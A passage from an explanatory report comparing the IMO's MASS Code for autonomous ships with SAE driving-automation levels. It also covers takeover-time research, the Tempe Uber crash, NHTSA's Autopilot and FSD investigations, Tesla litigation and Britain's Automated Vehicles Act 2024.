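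Friedman also asks whether software could run a shore centre. The Code defines a remote operator as a person, but it allows software to perform functions and allows functions to be performed from ashore. If software in the shore centre steered the ship, lawyers could argue over whether the steering was autonomous or remote. The table would still list the steering as "software, shore centre", which is what an inspector needs to know.

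Friedman suggests that keeping people in charge of ships might also help to solve a legal problem, even if it makes the ships less autonomous. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats pollution as something that humans cause, so she wonders whether a spill caused by a ship acting without human intervention would count as pollution.

### What the Code costs

The main drawback is the work of approving each ship individually. Owners have to produce and revise a large set of documents, and flag states need staff who can evaluate them. If a ship changes flag, its certificate becomes invalid, and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship complies. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records the concern that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee such ships. An understaffed authority could more easily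 administer a system based on degrees of autonomy, although it would learn less about the ships.

Panos Stavrakakis, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists, thinks the flexibility is worth having. In IMarEST's *MASS Code*, he argues that prescriptive rules can hinder efficiency and safety. But he expects adoption to be slow because shipping companies are conservative investors.

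There is also little experience to draw on, since few ships operate remotely or without a crew (IMO, 2026). Japan's national trial programme, one of the larger efforts, uses four vessels and two shore centres. At the May session, one delegation argued that nobody yet knew enough about shore centres to decide whether one could count as an extension of the bridge. The Code leaves this decision to each flag state.

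The IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments report how the voluntary Code works. In May its working group ran out of time to discuss how to organise this phase. The Maritime Safety Committee meets from 14 to 18 December 2026 (invitation to the *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so the framework for the phase was still undecided in early December. The IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version of the Code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

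Comparing ships is harder too. An insurer could quickly sort a hundred ships by degree of autonomy, but has no obvious way to sort a hundred tables. The standard form helps, though flag states don't have to complete every part of it. Liam Talbot, the other co-chair of the IMarEST group, warns in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* that operators, suppliers, classification societies and regulators might each translate the Code into their own taxonomy. The industry had this problem with competing autonomy scales and could have it again with design domains.

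Talbot considers the design domain the clearest example of the difficulty. Someone has to decide which measurements define its boundary, how the ship will detect that it is approaching that boundary, and what evidence would show that the fallback is safe. He does not see these questions as arguments against the Code, since a goal-based code is supposed to leave them to engineers and regulators, but he wants the industry to agree on common answers. That seems better than returning to degrees of autonomy, because the insurer's quick sort by degree would have grouped together ships with very different weaknesses.

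### The degrees in the trade press

Some descriptions of the Code still use the old scheme. In *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain, Morgan (2026) wrote that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy" and described each one. The Code can apply to a wide range of ships, with and without crews, but it does not specify which chapters apply to a Degree Three ship.

Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, published by the industry association Shipping Australia, argues that this habit is holding the Code back. Shahbakhsh accepts that the degrees gave the IMO a useful starting point for its review, but objects that a label makes autonomy look more fixed and hierarchical than it is. One function may be autonomous, another remotely controlled and a third handled by the crew, and the arrangement may change with the weather, the traffic or the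 connection to shore. People who deal with the ship need to know who has authority during a port approach and how control passes between ship and shore, which they cannot learn from its degree of autonomy.

Shahbakhsh also expects the language to keep developing and thinks the industry will need a more detailed way to describe levels of human involvement. Liability law may add to the pressure for some kind of ranking. At the May session, one state wanted the preamble to stress liability for ships with "higher levels of autonomy", including possible strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The adopted preamble does not mention liability, and the Code has no levels that a court could use to identify such ships. A legislature that wanted strict liability could tie it to a function instead, for example by making the owner strictly liable for a collision that happens while collision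 avoidance is running autonomously.

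## The SAE levels of driving automation

SAE's levels describe how a driver and a car's software divide the work of driving. They run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the software can do everything. SAE first published them in January 2014 in a standard called J3016, and took most of them from BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is a joint text with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The two bodies began work on a replacement in August 2023. DIN, the German standards body, lists the replacement as a committee draft in its project entry, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

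### The terms behind the levels

The "dynamic driving task" is everything a driver does in real time to operate a car in traffic: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time, so route-planning software does not affect the SAE level.

Monitoring the road means detecting and recognising objects and events, and preparing to respond to them. SAE distinguishes monitoring from being "receptive" to an alert. Someone who hears a fire alarm is receptive to it even if they weren't monitoring it.

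Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

Those conditions are called the operational design domain, a term the MASS Code also uses for a ship's functions. A feature's domain might be motorways in slow traffic and fair weather.

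### Who does what at each level

SAE derives the six levels from who performs each part of the work while a feature is switched on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
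| 3: conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At either level it must do so continuously and in response to traffic. A car with excellent emergency braking and no other automation is at Level 0, because the system brakes only for a moment. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front.

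The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver has to "supervise", which SAE defines as monitoring the feature, correcting its mistakes and doing the rest of the driving. That is much stricter than what HiveMQ, Atlassian or ServiceNow mean when they call an AI agent supervised. At Level 3 the person can do other things but must remain receptive to a "request to intervene", which the system issues if it reaches its limits. The system then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over.

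At Level 4 the person can go to sleep, because the system can always perform the fallback by itself. A feature that can usually pull over, but not on a bridge without a hard shoulder, is therefore still Level 3. Level 5 divides the work the same way as Level 4 but removes the limits on the domain, so the system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

Unlike the IMO's degrees, the SAE levels do not depend on where the person is. The person ready to take over a Level 3 car may sit in the driver's seat or in a control room.

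### One car on one trip

A level belongs to the feature in use and not to the car. SAE gives the example of a car with four features: adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. On a drive to a shopping centre, the level might change like this:

1. The driver leaves home through narrow streets with every feature off. This is Level 0.
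2. On a main road, cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. This is Level 1.
3. On the motorway the car steers too, and the driver watches the road. This is Level 2.
4. Traffic slows to a crawl. The driver switches on the traffic-jam feature and starts reading. This is Level 3.
5. Police are diverting cars around a crash, which the feature can't handle. It issues a request to intervene and the driver takes the wheel, which returns the car to Level 0.
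6. The driver gets out at the shopping centre and the car finds a parking space. This is Level 4.

A salesperson could truthfully say that this car has Level 4 automation, although its driver had to watch the road for most of the trip. A law that placed duties on "Level 4 cars" would have the same problem. SAE therefore recommends naming the system and saying whether it is engaged. The distinction between vehicle and feature matters less for a vehicle that only software drives, such as a driverless taxi, because the vehicle and its one feature have effectively the same level.

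Steps 3 and 4 may also feel alike to the driver. The car steers, brakes and accelerates in both, but a driver who reads is neglecting the job only in step 3.

### The manufacturer's intention

According to SAE, a driving feature's level describes what the manufacturer designed it to do, and no set of tests can conclusively identify that level. A prototype robotaxi with a test driver at the wheel is already Level 4 if its makers intend to sell it as Level 4. Similarly, under the standard, a person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as ready to take over.

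This makes the levels awkward to base legal duties on. Suppose a law made manufacturers pay for any crash that happened while a Level 3 feature was driving. A company with a very capable motorway feature could avoid paying by declaring it Level 2 and instructing drivers to keep watching the road. SAE's definitions seem to permit this, since they set minimum capabilities for each level and the user's role depends partly on the instructions that come with the car.

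Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, discusses the opposite temptation, to overstate a feature's level, in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). She argues that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability and that its competitors would probably expose it. Competitors have less reason to complain about a company that understates a feature's level.

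A feature's level does not measure how safe it is. SAE sets no requirements in the standard and warns readers not to call a feature unsafe because it falls short of Level 4. A taxi that pulled over every kilometre and waited for help could qualify as Level 4 if it always stopped safely.

### A campus shuttle and a city robotaxi

A slow campus shuttle and a city robotaxi are both Level 4, the level that Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, gives for the robotaxis of the American company Waymo. The shuttle might follow one fixed loop at 15 miles per hour, in daylight and dry weather, and can usually stop where it is if a sensor fails. The robotaxi has to deal with fast traffic, cyclists and roadworks across a whole city, and stopping in the wrong lane could cause a crash.

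The number is therefore a poor measure of how hard the driving is. SAE points out that Level 4 shuttles have run on enclosed tracks at airports for decades. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in bad weather is harder to engineer than these shuttles.

Who does the driving and where they do it are separate questions, but SAE acknowledges that its standard "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". It recommends describing any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 by both its level and its design domain, a combination it calls a usage specification. A usage specification still does not cover performance, as two companies could run Level 4 taxis on the same streets and have very different crash rates.

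People may still help a Level 4 vehicle. Wendling describes a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in the operations centre steers it past with a joystick, that is remote driving, and she classifies the vehicle as Level 3. If the person sends an instruction and the vehicle does the manoeuvring, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4.

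The boundary is less clear than her example suggests. The standard describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks at the roadside and then returns to its yard under a remote driver's control. The vehicle still counts as Level 4 because it reached safety by itself before the remote driver took over. A company could argue that a taxi waiting behind a double-parked car is also safe, and so keeps its level when a remote driver takes over.

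### Whether the levels form a ladder

SAE describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that a system at a higher level is not necessarily better, more technically sophisticated or deployed later. SAE also considers fractional levels such as 2.5 incorrect.

Few people use them that way. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) reviewed criticisms of the standard in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* and found that people widely treat the levels as ordinal, seeing higher numbers as more advanced or desirable. For example, some suppliers advertise "Level 2+" systems, though Wendling insists that no such level exists.

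Kim and colleagues trace one version of the complaint to Stayton and Stilgoe, who argued in 2020 that the levels present automation as a linear progression in which machines take over human tasks one by one and more automation is always better. Stayton and Stilgoe also objected that the levels leave out the surroundings and infrastructure that automated cars depend on.

SAE's denial goes too far in one respect, because the levels do rank how much of the driving the system does. At each level in the table, the system does every driving task it did at the level below. SAE itself groups Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving systems", and lists a "step-wise progression" among its changes to the German scheme. Unlike the IMO's degrees, the levels can support a rule for "Level 3 and above", because every feature in that group does all the driving while it is on.

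But Stayton and Stilgoe are right that this order does not measure progress, and that automation does more than remove tasks. A Level 2 driver no longer steers but has to supervise software, a job that a Level 0 driver doesn't have. Crash data and driver studies are needed to find out whether people do that job well, because the level doesn't measure it.

### The gap at Level 3

Another objection concerns what a Level 3 car should do when nobody responds to its request to intervene. Under the standard, the system "disengages an appropriate time after issuing a request", so if the person has fainted, the car could be left with no driver.

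Inagaki and Sheridan (2018), in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, worked out the best design for such a request. (Sheridan also helped devise the ten-level scale of 1978.) They showed that a Level 3 system with this design can no longer properly be called "conditional driving automation", and concluded that the definition is incomplete and at least one level is missing.

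*SAE J3016 の自動運転レベル定義の不備を解消するには* (Inagaki, 2018), which explains in Japanese how to fix the SAE definitions, places the best kind of takeover request at level 5 of the older scale, where the computer needs the person's approval to act. The action here is handing over control, so the car keeps driving itself if the person doesn't respond. A car whose automation switches off after a few seconds is closer to level 6, where the computer acts unless the person objects.

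A car with the better design fits neither Level 3, because it no longer depends on the person to respond, nor Level 4, because it may not always be able to reach a safe stop. Inagaki notes that the 2014 edition covered such a car, since Level 4 then meant a system that did all the driving and kept control if the driver ignored its request. One of the two remedies is to bring that category back.

The 2021 edition only partly addresses the problem. It allows a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane when the driver doesn't respond, but this is optional and doesn't affect a car's level. Two cars could both be Level 3 even if one stops when its driver faints and the other just switches off its automation.

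### What drivers understand

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Vehicle Automation Modes emphasize the responsibilities of a self-driving vehicle user* (2021) that the levels reflect an engineer's view of the car, whereas a driver needs to know what to do. He would keep the levels for engineering and add a separate set of categories for public discussion.

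There is good evidence that the public is confused. Kim and colleagues cite a survey by Harms and colleagues in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first car with a Level 3 system had reached the European market. Whether the levels cause this confusion is harder to show. Kim and colleagues found that owners' manuals for several Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, use the manufacturers' product names instead of SAE levels. Product names that contain the word "pilot" may therefore mislead drivers more than the levels do.

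Specialists also have trouble with the terms. SAE excludes lane keeping assistance from its levels because such systems intervene only momentarily. Kim and colleagues count it as Level 1, apparently because they use the term for a feature that continuously keeps the car centred.

### SAE's defence

Wendling replies to the critics that J3016 is a convention, a shared vocabulary that "could be other than it is" but is comprehensive and consistent. She adds that people couldn't have these arguments without it. She considers it an engineering document that isn't really aimed at the public, for whom SAE has published a simpler chart. She admits that the chart's designers found no correct way to show the monitoring of the road, which is the task that separates Level 2 from Level 3.

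This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the levels as a safety standard. It works less well against Koopman, because SAE's guiding principles include being useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". SAE also lists settling the scope of laws and regulations among the purposes of the levels, so it should expect legislators to use them.

*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how the standard's vocabulary grew from a list of technical terms to include the roles of people, and later fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

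### Three modes for the driver

BASt, whose levels SAE had adopted, published a simpler scheme for the public in 2021. As Kim and colleagues describe it, it follows categories from Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessment programme, and has three modes:

- Assisted: the system helps, but the driver remains fully responsible.
- Automated: the car is in full control, but the driver must resume driving when it asks.
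- Autonomous: the car controls everything and the driver does not have to intervene.

On the trip to the shopping centre, cruise control and motorway assistance would both count as assisted driving, which makes sense for the driver, who has to watch the road when using either. The traffic-jam feature would count as automated and the valet parking as autonomous, so the mode would change only when the driver's duty changes.

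The scheme has its own drawbacks. "Automated" and "autonomous" are easy to mix up, and the campus shuttle and the robotaxi would still share a label. It also doesn't account for how long a driver has to respond, a factor that Rødseth and Wennersberg consider essential for ships.

Simplifying the names of the levels further might make them clearer but would hide the Level 3 user's duty to stay awake. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports surveys that compared SAE's levels with a set of labels written for consumers. The new labels brought mixed benefits, and with both sets people were best at telling the extremes apart. The researchers therefore proposed just two labels, "driving" and "riding". Level 3 doesn't fit either label well, because the person isn't driving but can't fall asleep like a passenger.

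Kim and colleagues also held a workshop with seven European experts from research, industry and government. They concluded that a future scheme should describe what the system can do, and where, separately from what the person must do. Seven people are a small sample, and Kim and colleagues concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to find. The workshop also showed that regulators and manufacturers already cope by using the levels to introduce the subject, then switching to specific features when they write requirements or decide what to build.

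## What happened when drivers had to supervise

SAE's Level 2 requires a driver who watches the road while the car steers, and Level 3 requires a person who can take over when alerted. A feature keeps its level even if its users don't meet these requirements. Researchers have measured how people perform in both roles, and US investigators have examined hundreds of crashes in which someone was supposed to be watching the road.

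### How long it takes to take over

Takeover time is how long a driver needs to resume control, usually measured from the car's request until the driver brakes or steers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. A typical driver in these experiments would therefore have taken over in time from a Level 3 system, which keeps driving for several seconds after its request.

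A car also has to allow for slow drivers, and the average response time doesn't show them. Suppose nine drivers respond in 2 seconds and one takes 12. The average is 3 seconds, but if their cars switched off the automation after 5, one car would be left with nobody driving it. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make this point about their own data, noting that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. The spread also rose with the averages, so the conditions that slowed drivers down also made them less predictable.

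Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something that occupied their eyes. Level 3 is meant to allow these activities. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Practice may help less on the road, because the owner of a reliable car might go months without a request. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

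These studies measured only how fast drivers responded, not how safely. A driver who grabbed the wheel within a second but swerved into the next lane would still have had a good takeover time.

Level 2 drivers have a harder job in one respect, because they may get no request to take over. They have to notice when the car has missed something, which they can do only if they are still watching the road. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, and researchers at MIT published a study of 20 volunteers who drove cars with driver assistance for a month. Half drove a Volvo that could keep itself centered in its lane. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using that feature as they had been at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as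 when they drove manually.

The change over the month matters for how regulators test such features, because an afternoon trial would have missed it. But ten drivers are a small group, and a driver with both hands off the wheel can still be watching the road.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

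The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB presentation reported in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Meanwhile, the operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone.

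Those 5.6 seconds are about twice the average takeover time in the experiments, but the experiments usually measured that time from an alert, and the operator had no timely warning. The system did not detect that a collision was imminent until it was too late to respond within its design limits. METRO Magazine reported that Uber's set-up also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while the experimental system was driving.

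The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. It traced these faults to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB wanted the federal road-safety regulator to check whether companies' plans for testing such cars on public roads included adequate monitoring of the operator's engagement.

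The SAE level would not have helped much in predicting this crash, because a prototype can count as Level 4 while its safety depends on a test driver. The operator was also an employee at work, so her case is a warning against relying on training and a contract to keep people attentive.

### What investigators found in 956 Autopilot crashes

Most of the official evidence on ordinary drivers concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. Tesla classifies it as Level 2. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working.

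NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the investigation, explains that it set aside 489 of them. In those cases it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated for some other reason. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

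| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 |
| The driver switched off automatic steering, apparently by accident, and the Tesla left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) puts this at five seconds or more in 59 crashes, including 19 with ten seconds or more. It was under two seconds in only 8 crashes.

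Few of the drivers used that time. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the impact. In one crash, in North Carolina in March 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

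These drivers had still met the criteria Tesla's software used to judge whether they were engaged. Passing those checks was easier than paying attention, so a company could not have proved supervision by citing them.

The 111 accidental override crashes have a different cause. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot's automatic steering switched off but its cruise control stayed on. In SAE's terms, the car had dropped from Level 2 to Level 1, and the driver now had to steer. Many drivers seem not to have noticed. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. The SAE definitions correctly describe the driver's duty before and after the change, but drivers have to know that the level has changed to know which duty applies.

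NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems. In the other systems it tested, lane centring paused when the driver adjusted the steering and then resumed automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched off its steering, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving. All of these systems were Level 2 and gave drivers the same duty, so the level could not have shown this difference.

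NHTSA's investigation looked at a set of crashes, which leaves out drivers who noticed a stopped fire engine and braked in time, so it can't show what share of Autopilot users pay attention. It can't provide a crash rate either, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes automatically when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. The agency therefore relied on how the crashes happened instead of comparing simple rates. This evidence is enough to support its narrower conclusion that Autopilot's controls did not sufficiently ensure that drivers paid attention.

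### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update, accepting that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes larger warnings on some models, closer to the driver's line of sight, and a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers if the car repeatedly detected that they weren't paying attention.

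NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened another into whether the remedy was adequate (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it (ABC 17 News, *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*). NHTSA tested cars with and without the update and could not identify a difference in when the warnings to the driver began.

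By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99%, an excellent result for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers watch the road.

### When a driver has no time to step in

Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also handles city streets. Tesla classifies it as Level 2 too, and now sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In both, NHTSA is asking whether even an attentive driver would have had time to act.

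One NHTSA investigation covers crashes in poor visibility, such as glare or dust. FSD uses only cameras to monitor the road, and it is supposed to detect when they no longer work well and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either missed the camera problem or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

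In March 2026 NHTSA moved this investigation to a more advanced stage, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and added six more incidents. The agency is examining whether FSD can alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond", which is close to Rødseth and Wennersberg's timing condition for ships. The SAE definition of Level 2 has no such condition, because the driver is supposed to be watching the whole time.

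The other investigation, into traffic violations, opened in October 2025. At that point, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove into an intersection against a red light. At least some of these cars seem to have stopped completely before driving on. Other reports describe cars entering the opposite lane with little warning to the driver.

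A driver who sees the car stop at a red light can reasonably assume it has recognised the light. If it then pulls away, the driver has to notice, realise this is a mistake and brake, perhaps within a second or two. NHTSA is therefore asking whether sudden manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". If they do, drivers could not solve the problem just by paying closer attention. Both investigations were still open in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

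### Names and the Benavides verdict

In its crash analysis, NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other companies tend to use words such as "assist" or "team". The agency did not measure how many crashes the name contributed to, and the name's effect would be hard to separate from that of the car's behaviour.

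The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case about Tesla's advertising, so it did not need to prove that the company's names for driver assistance caused crashes. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's conclusion that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" or lose its licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days.

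Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Tesla also asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order.

In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Tesla buyers in a separate case could not sue as a class, because nothing proved that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The court did not decide whether the statement was misleading.

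The most important verdict so far came from a Miami jury in August 2025, over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A man was driving a Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

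The driver was clearly neglecting his duty to supervise under Level 2. The jury held him mainly responsible but assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla owed $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

A jury might look beyond the driver partly because of what Tesla had told people about his role. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pre-trial opinion mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". This is almost the opposite of what SAE requires at Level 2, the level Tesla itself assigned to the system.

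Tesla's supporters think the verdict went too far. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, given that the jury mostly blamed the driver. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to a duty on manufacturers to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. This objection is serious because a company needs some way to know in advance which safeguards will be enough. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and the Chamber's brief as filed in July.

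Tesla has settled other cases before trial, including one over a driver who died in California in 2023 when a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across the road. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The terms of the settlement, announced in September 2026, are confidential.

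Benavides is a useful warning for a legislature considering tying liability to autonomy levels. Everyone could agree on the car's level and the driver's duty, but the court still had to examine the car's design and how Tesla sold it.

### Level 3 cars on sale

Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, in Germany in 2022 and later in parts of the United States. The system let drivers look away from the road, but at first only in slow traffic on certain motorways, at up to 60 kilometres per hour in Germany. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class, a decision that press reports attributed to weak demand and high costs.

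These are commercial reasons, and they don't show that Level 3 drivers failed to take over in time. Few people bought the cars, and the cars drove slowly, so it would be hard to judge their safety from the crash record. Still, the takeover studies help explain the costs. A manufacturer must build a system that can drive unsupervised and can also predict its own limits early enough for the slowest user to take over. A manufacturer that has to do this much may prefer to build a Level 4 system, which can always stop safely by itself, or to sell a cheaper Level 2 feature that the driver must supervise.

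### Driverless taxis

The available figures for Waymo's Level 4 taxis suggest that risk does not rise with the level number. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January of that year. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, and serious crashes are rare, so the 85% estimate is based on very few crashes.

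These percentages can't be compared with NHTSA's 467 Autopilot crashes to show how much safer Level 4 is than Level 2, if it is safer at all. Waymo's figures are rates per mile, while NHTSA's are counts, with no reliable record of how far people drove with Autopilot on or how many crashes Tesla never heard about. The driving also differs. Waymo chooses the streets its taxis use and maintains the whole fleet, whereas Tesla's customers decide when to switch Autopilot on, often on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile but speeds are high.

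When a driver supervises self-driving software, it can take time to establish which of them was driving during a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman. Suspicion first fell on the car's self-driving software, but federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, as the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports. This doubt doesn't arise with a driverless taxi unless someone was controlling it remotely.

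Cars without drivers also fail in other ways. Waymo's cars have broken the rules for passing school buses, and Waymo issued a software fix in November 2025. According to a news summary in CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*, NHTSA opened an inquiry into that fix a year later, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed it.

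The school-bus problem is a fault in how the software drives, and Waymo can look for it by testing the software. The Autopilot crashes also depended on what people did while the software was driving. Tesla's Level 2 label was correct about the driver's duty in every crash, but regulators had to study drivers to find out whether they would perform it.

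## The British law that defines self-driving without SAE levels

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car will count as self-driving only if the government is satisfied that it can drive safely and legally with nobody watching the road. Most of the Act was not yet in force in mid-2026. The Act does not use SAE levels. It follows a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend changes to the law. Their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), explains why they decided against levels.

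### Why the Law Commissions did not use levels

An SAE level records what a manufacturer designed a feature to do. The Law Commissions wanted a regulator to check what the feature can do, because the result would determine whether prosecutors could blame the person in the driving seat. They noted that SAE describes its standard as "technical rather than legal".

Their consultations had also shown that even people working in the field disagreed about what each level covers. People often referred to SAE's summary tables instead of the full 41-page standard. A common mistake was to think that only a Level 5 car can finish a trip without human help, although a Level 4 car can too if the whole trip is within its design domain.

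The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 was a more technical problem. SAE requires a Level 4 system to be able to make a safe stop, but this can mean stopping in its lane, which a Level 3 car may also do in an emergency. A regulator who found the two cars blocking a motorway could not tell which was which, and the Law Commissions decided not to try to distinguish the two levels.

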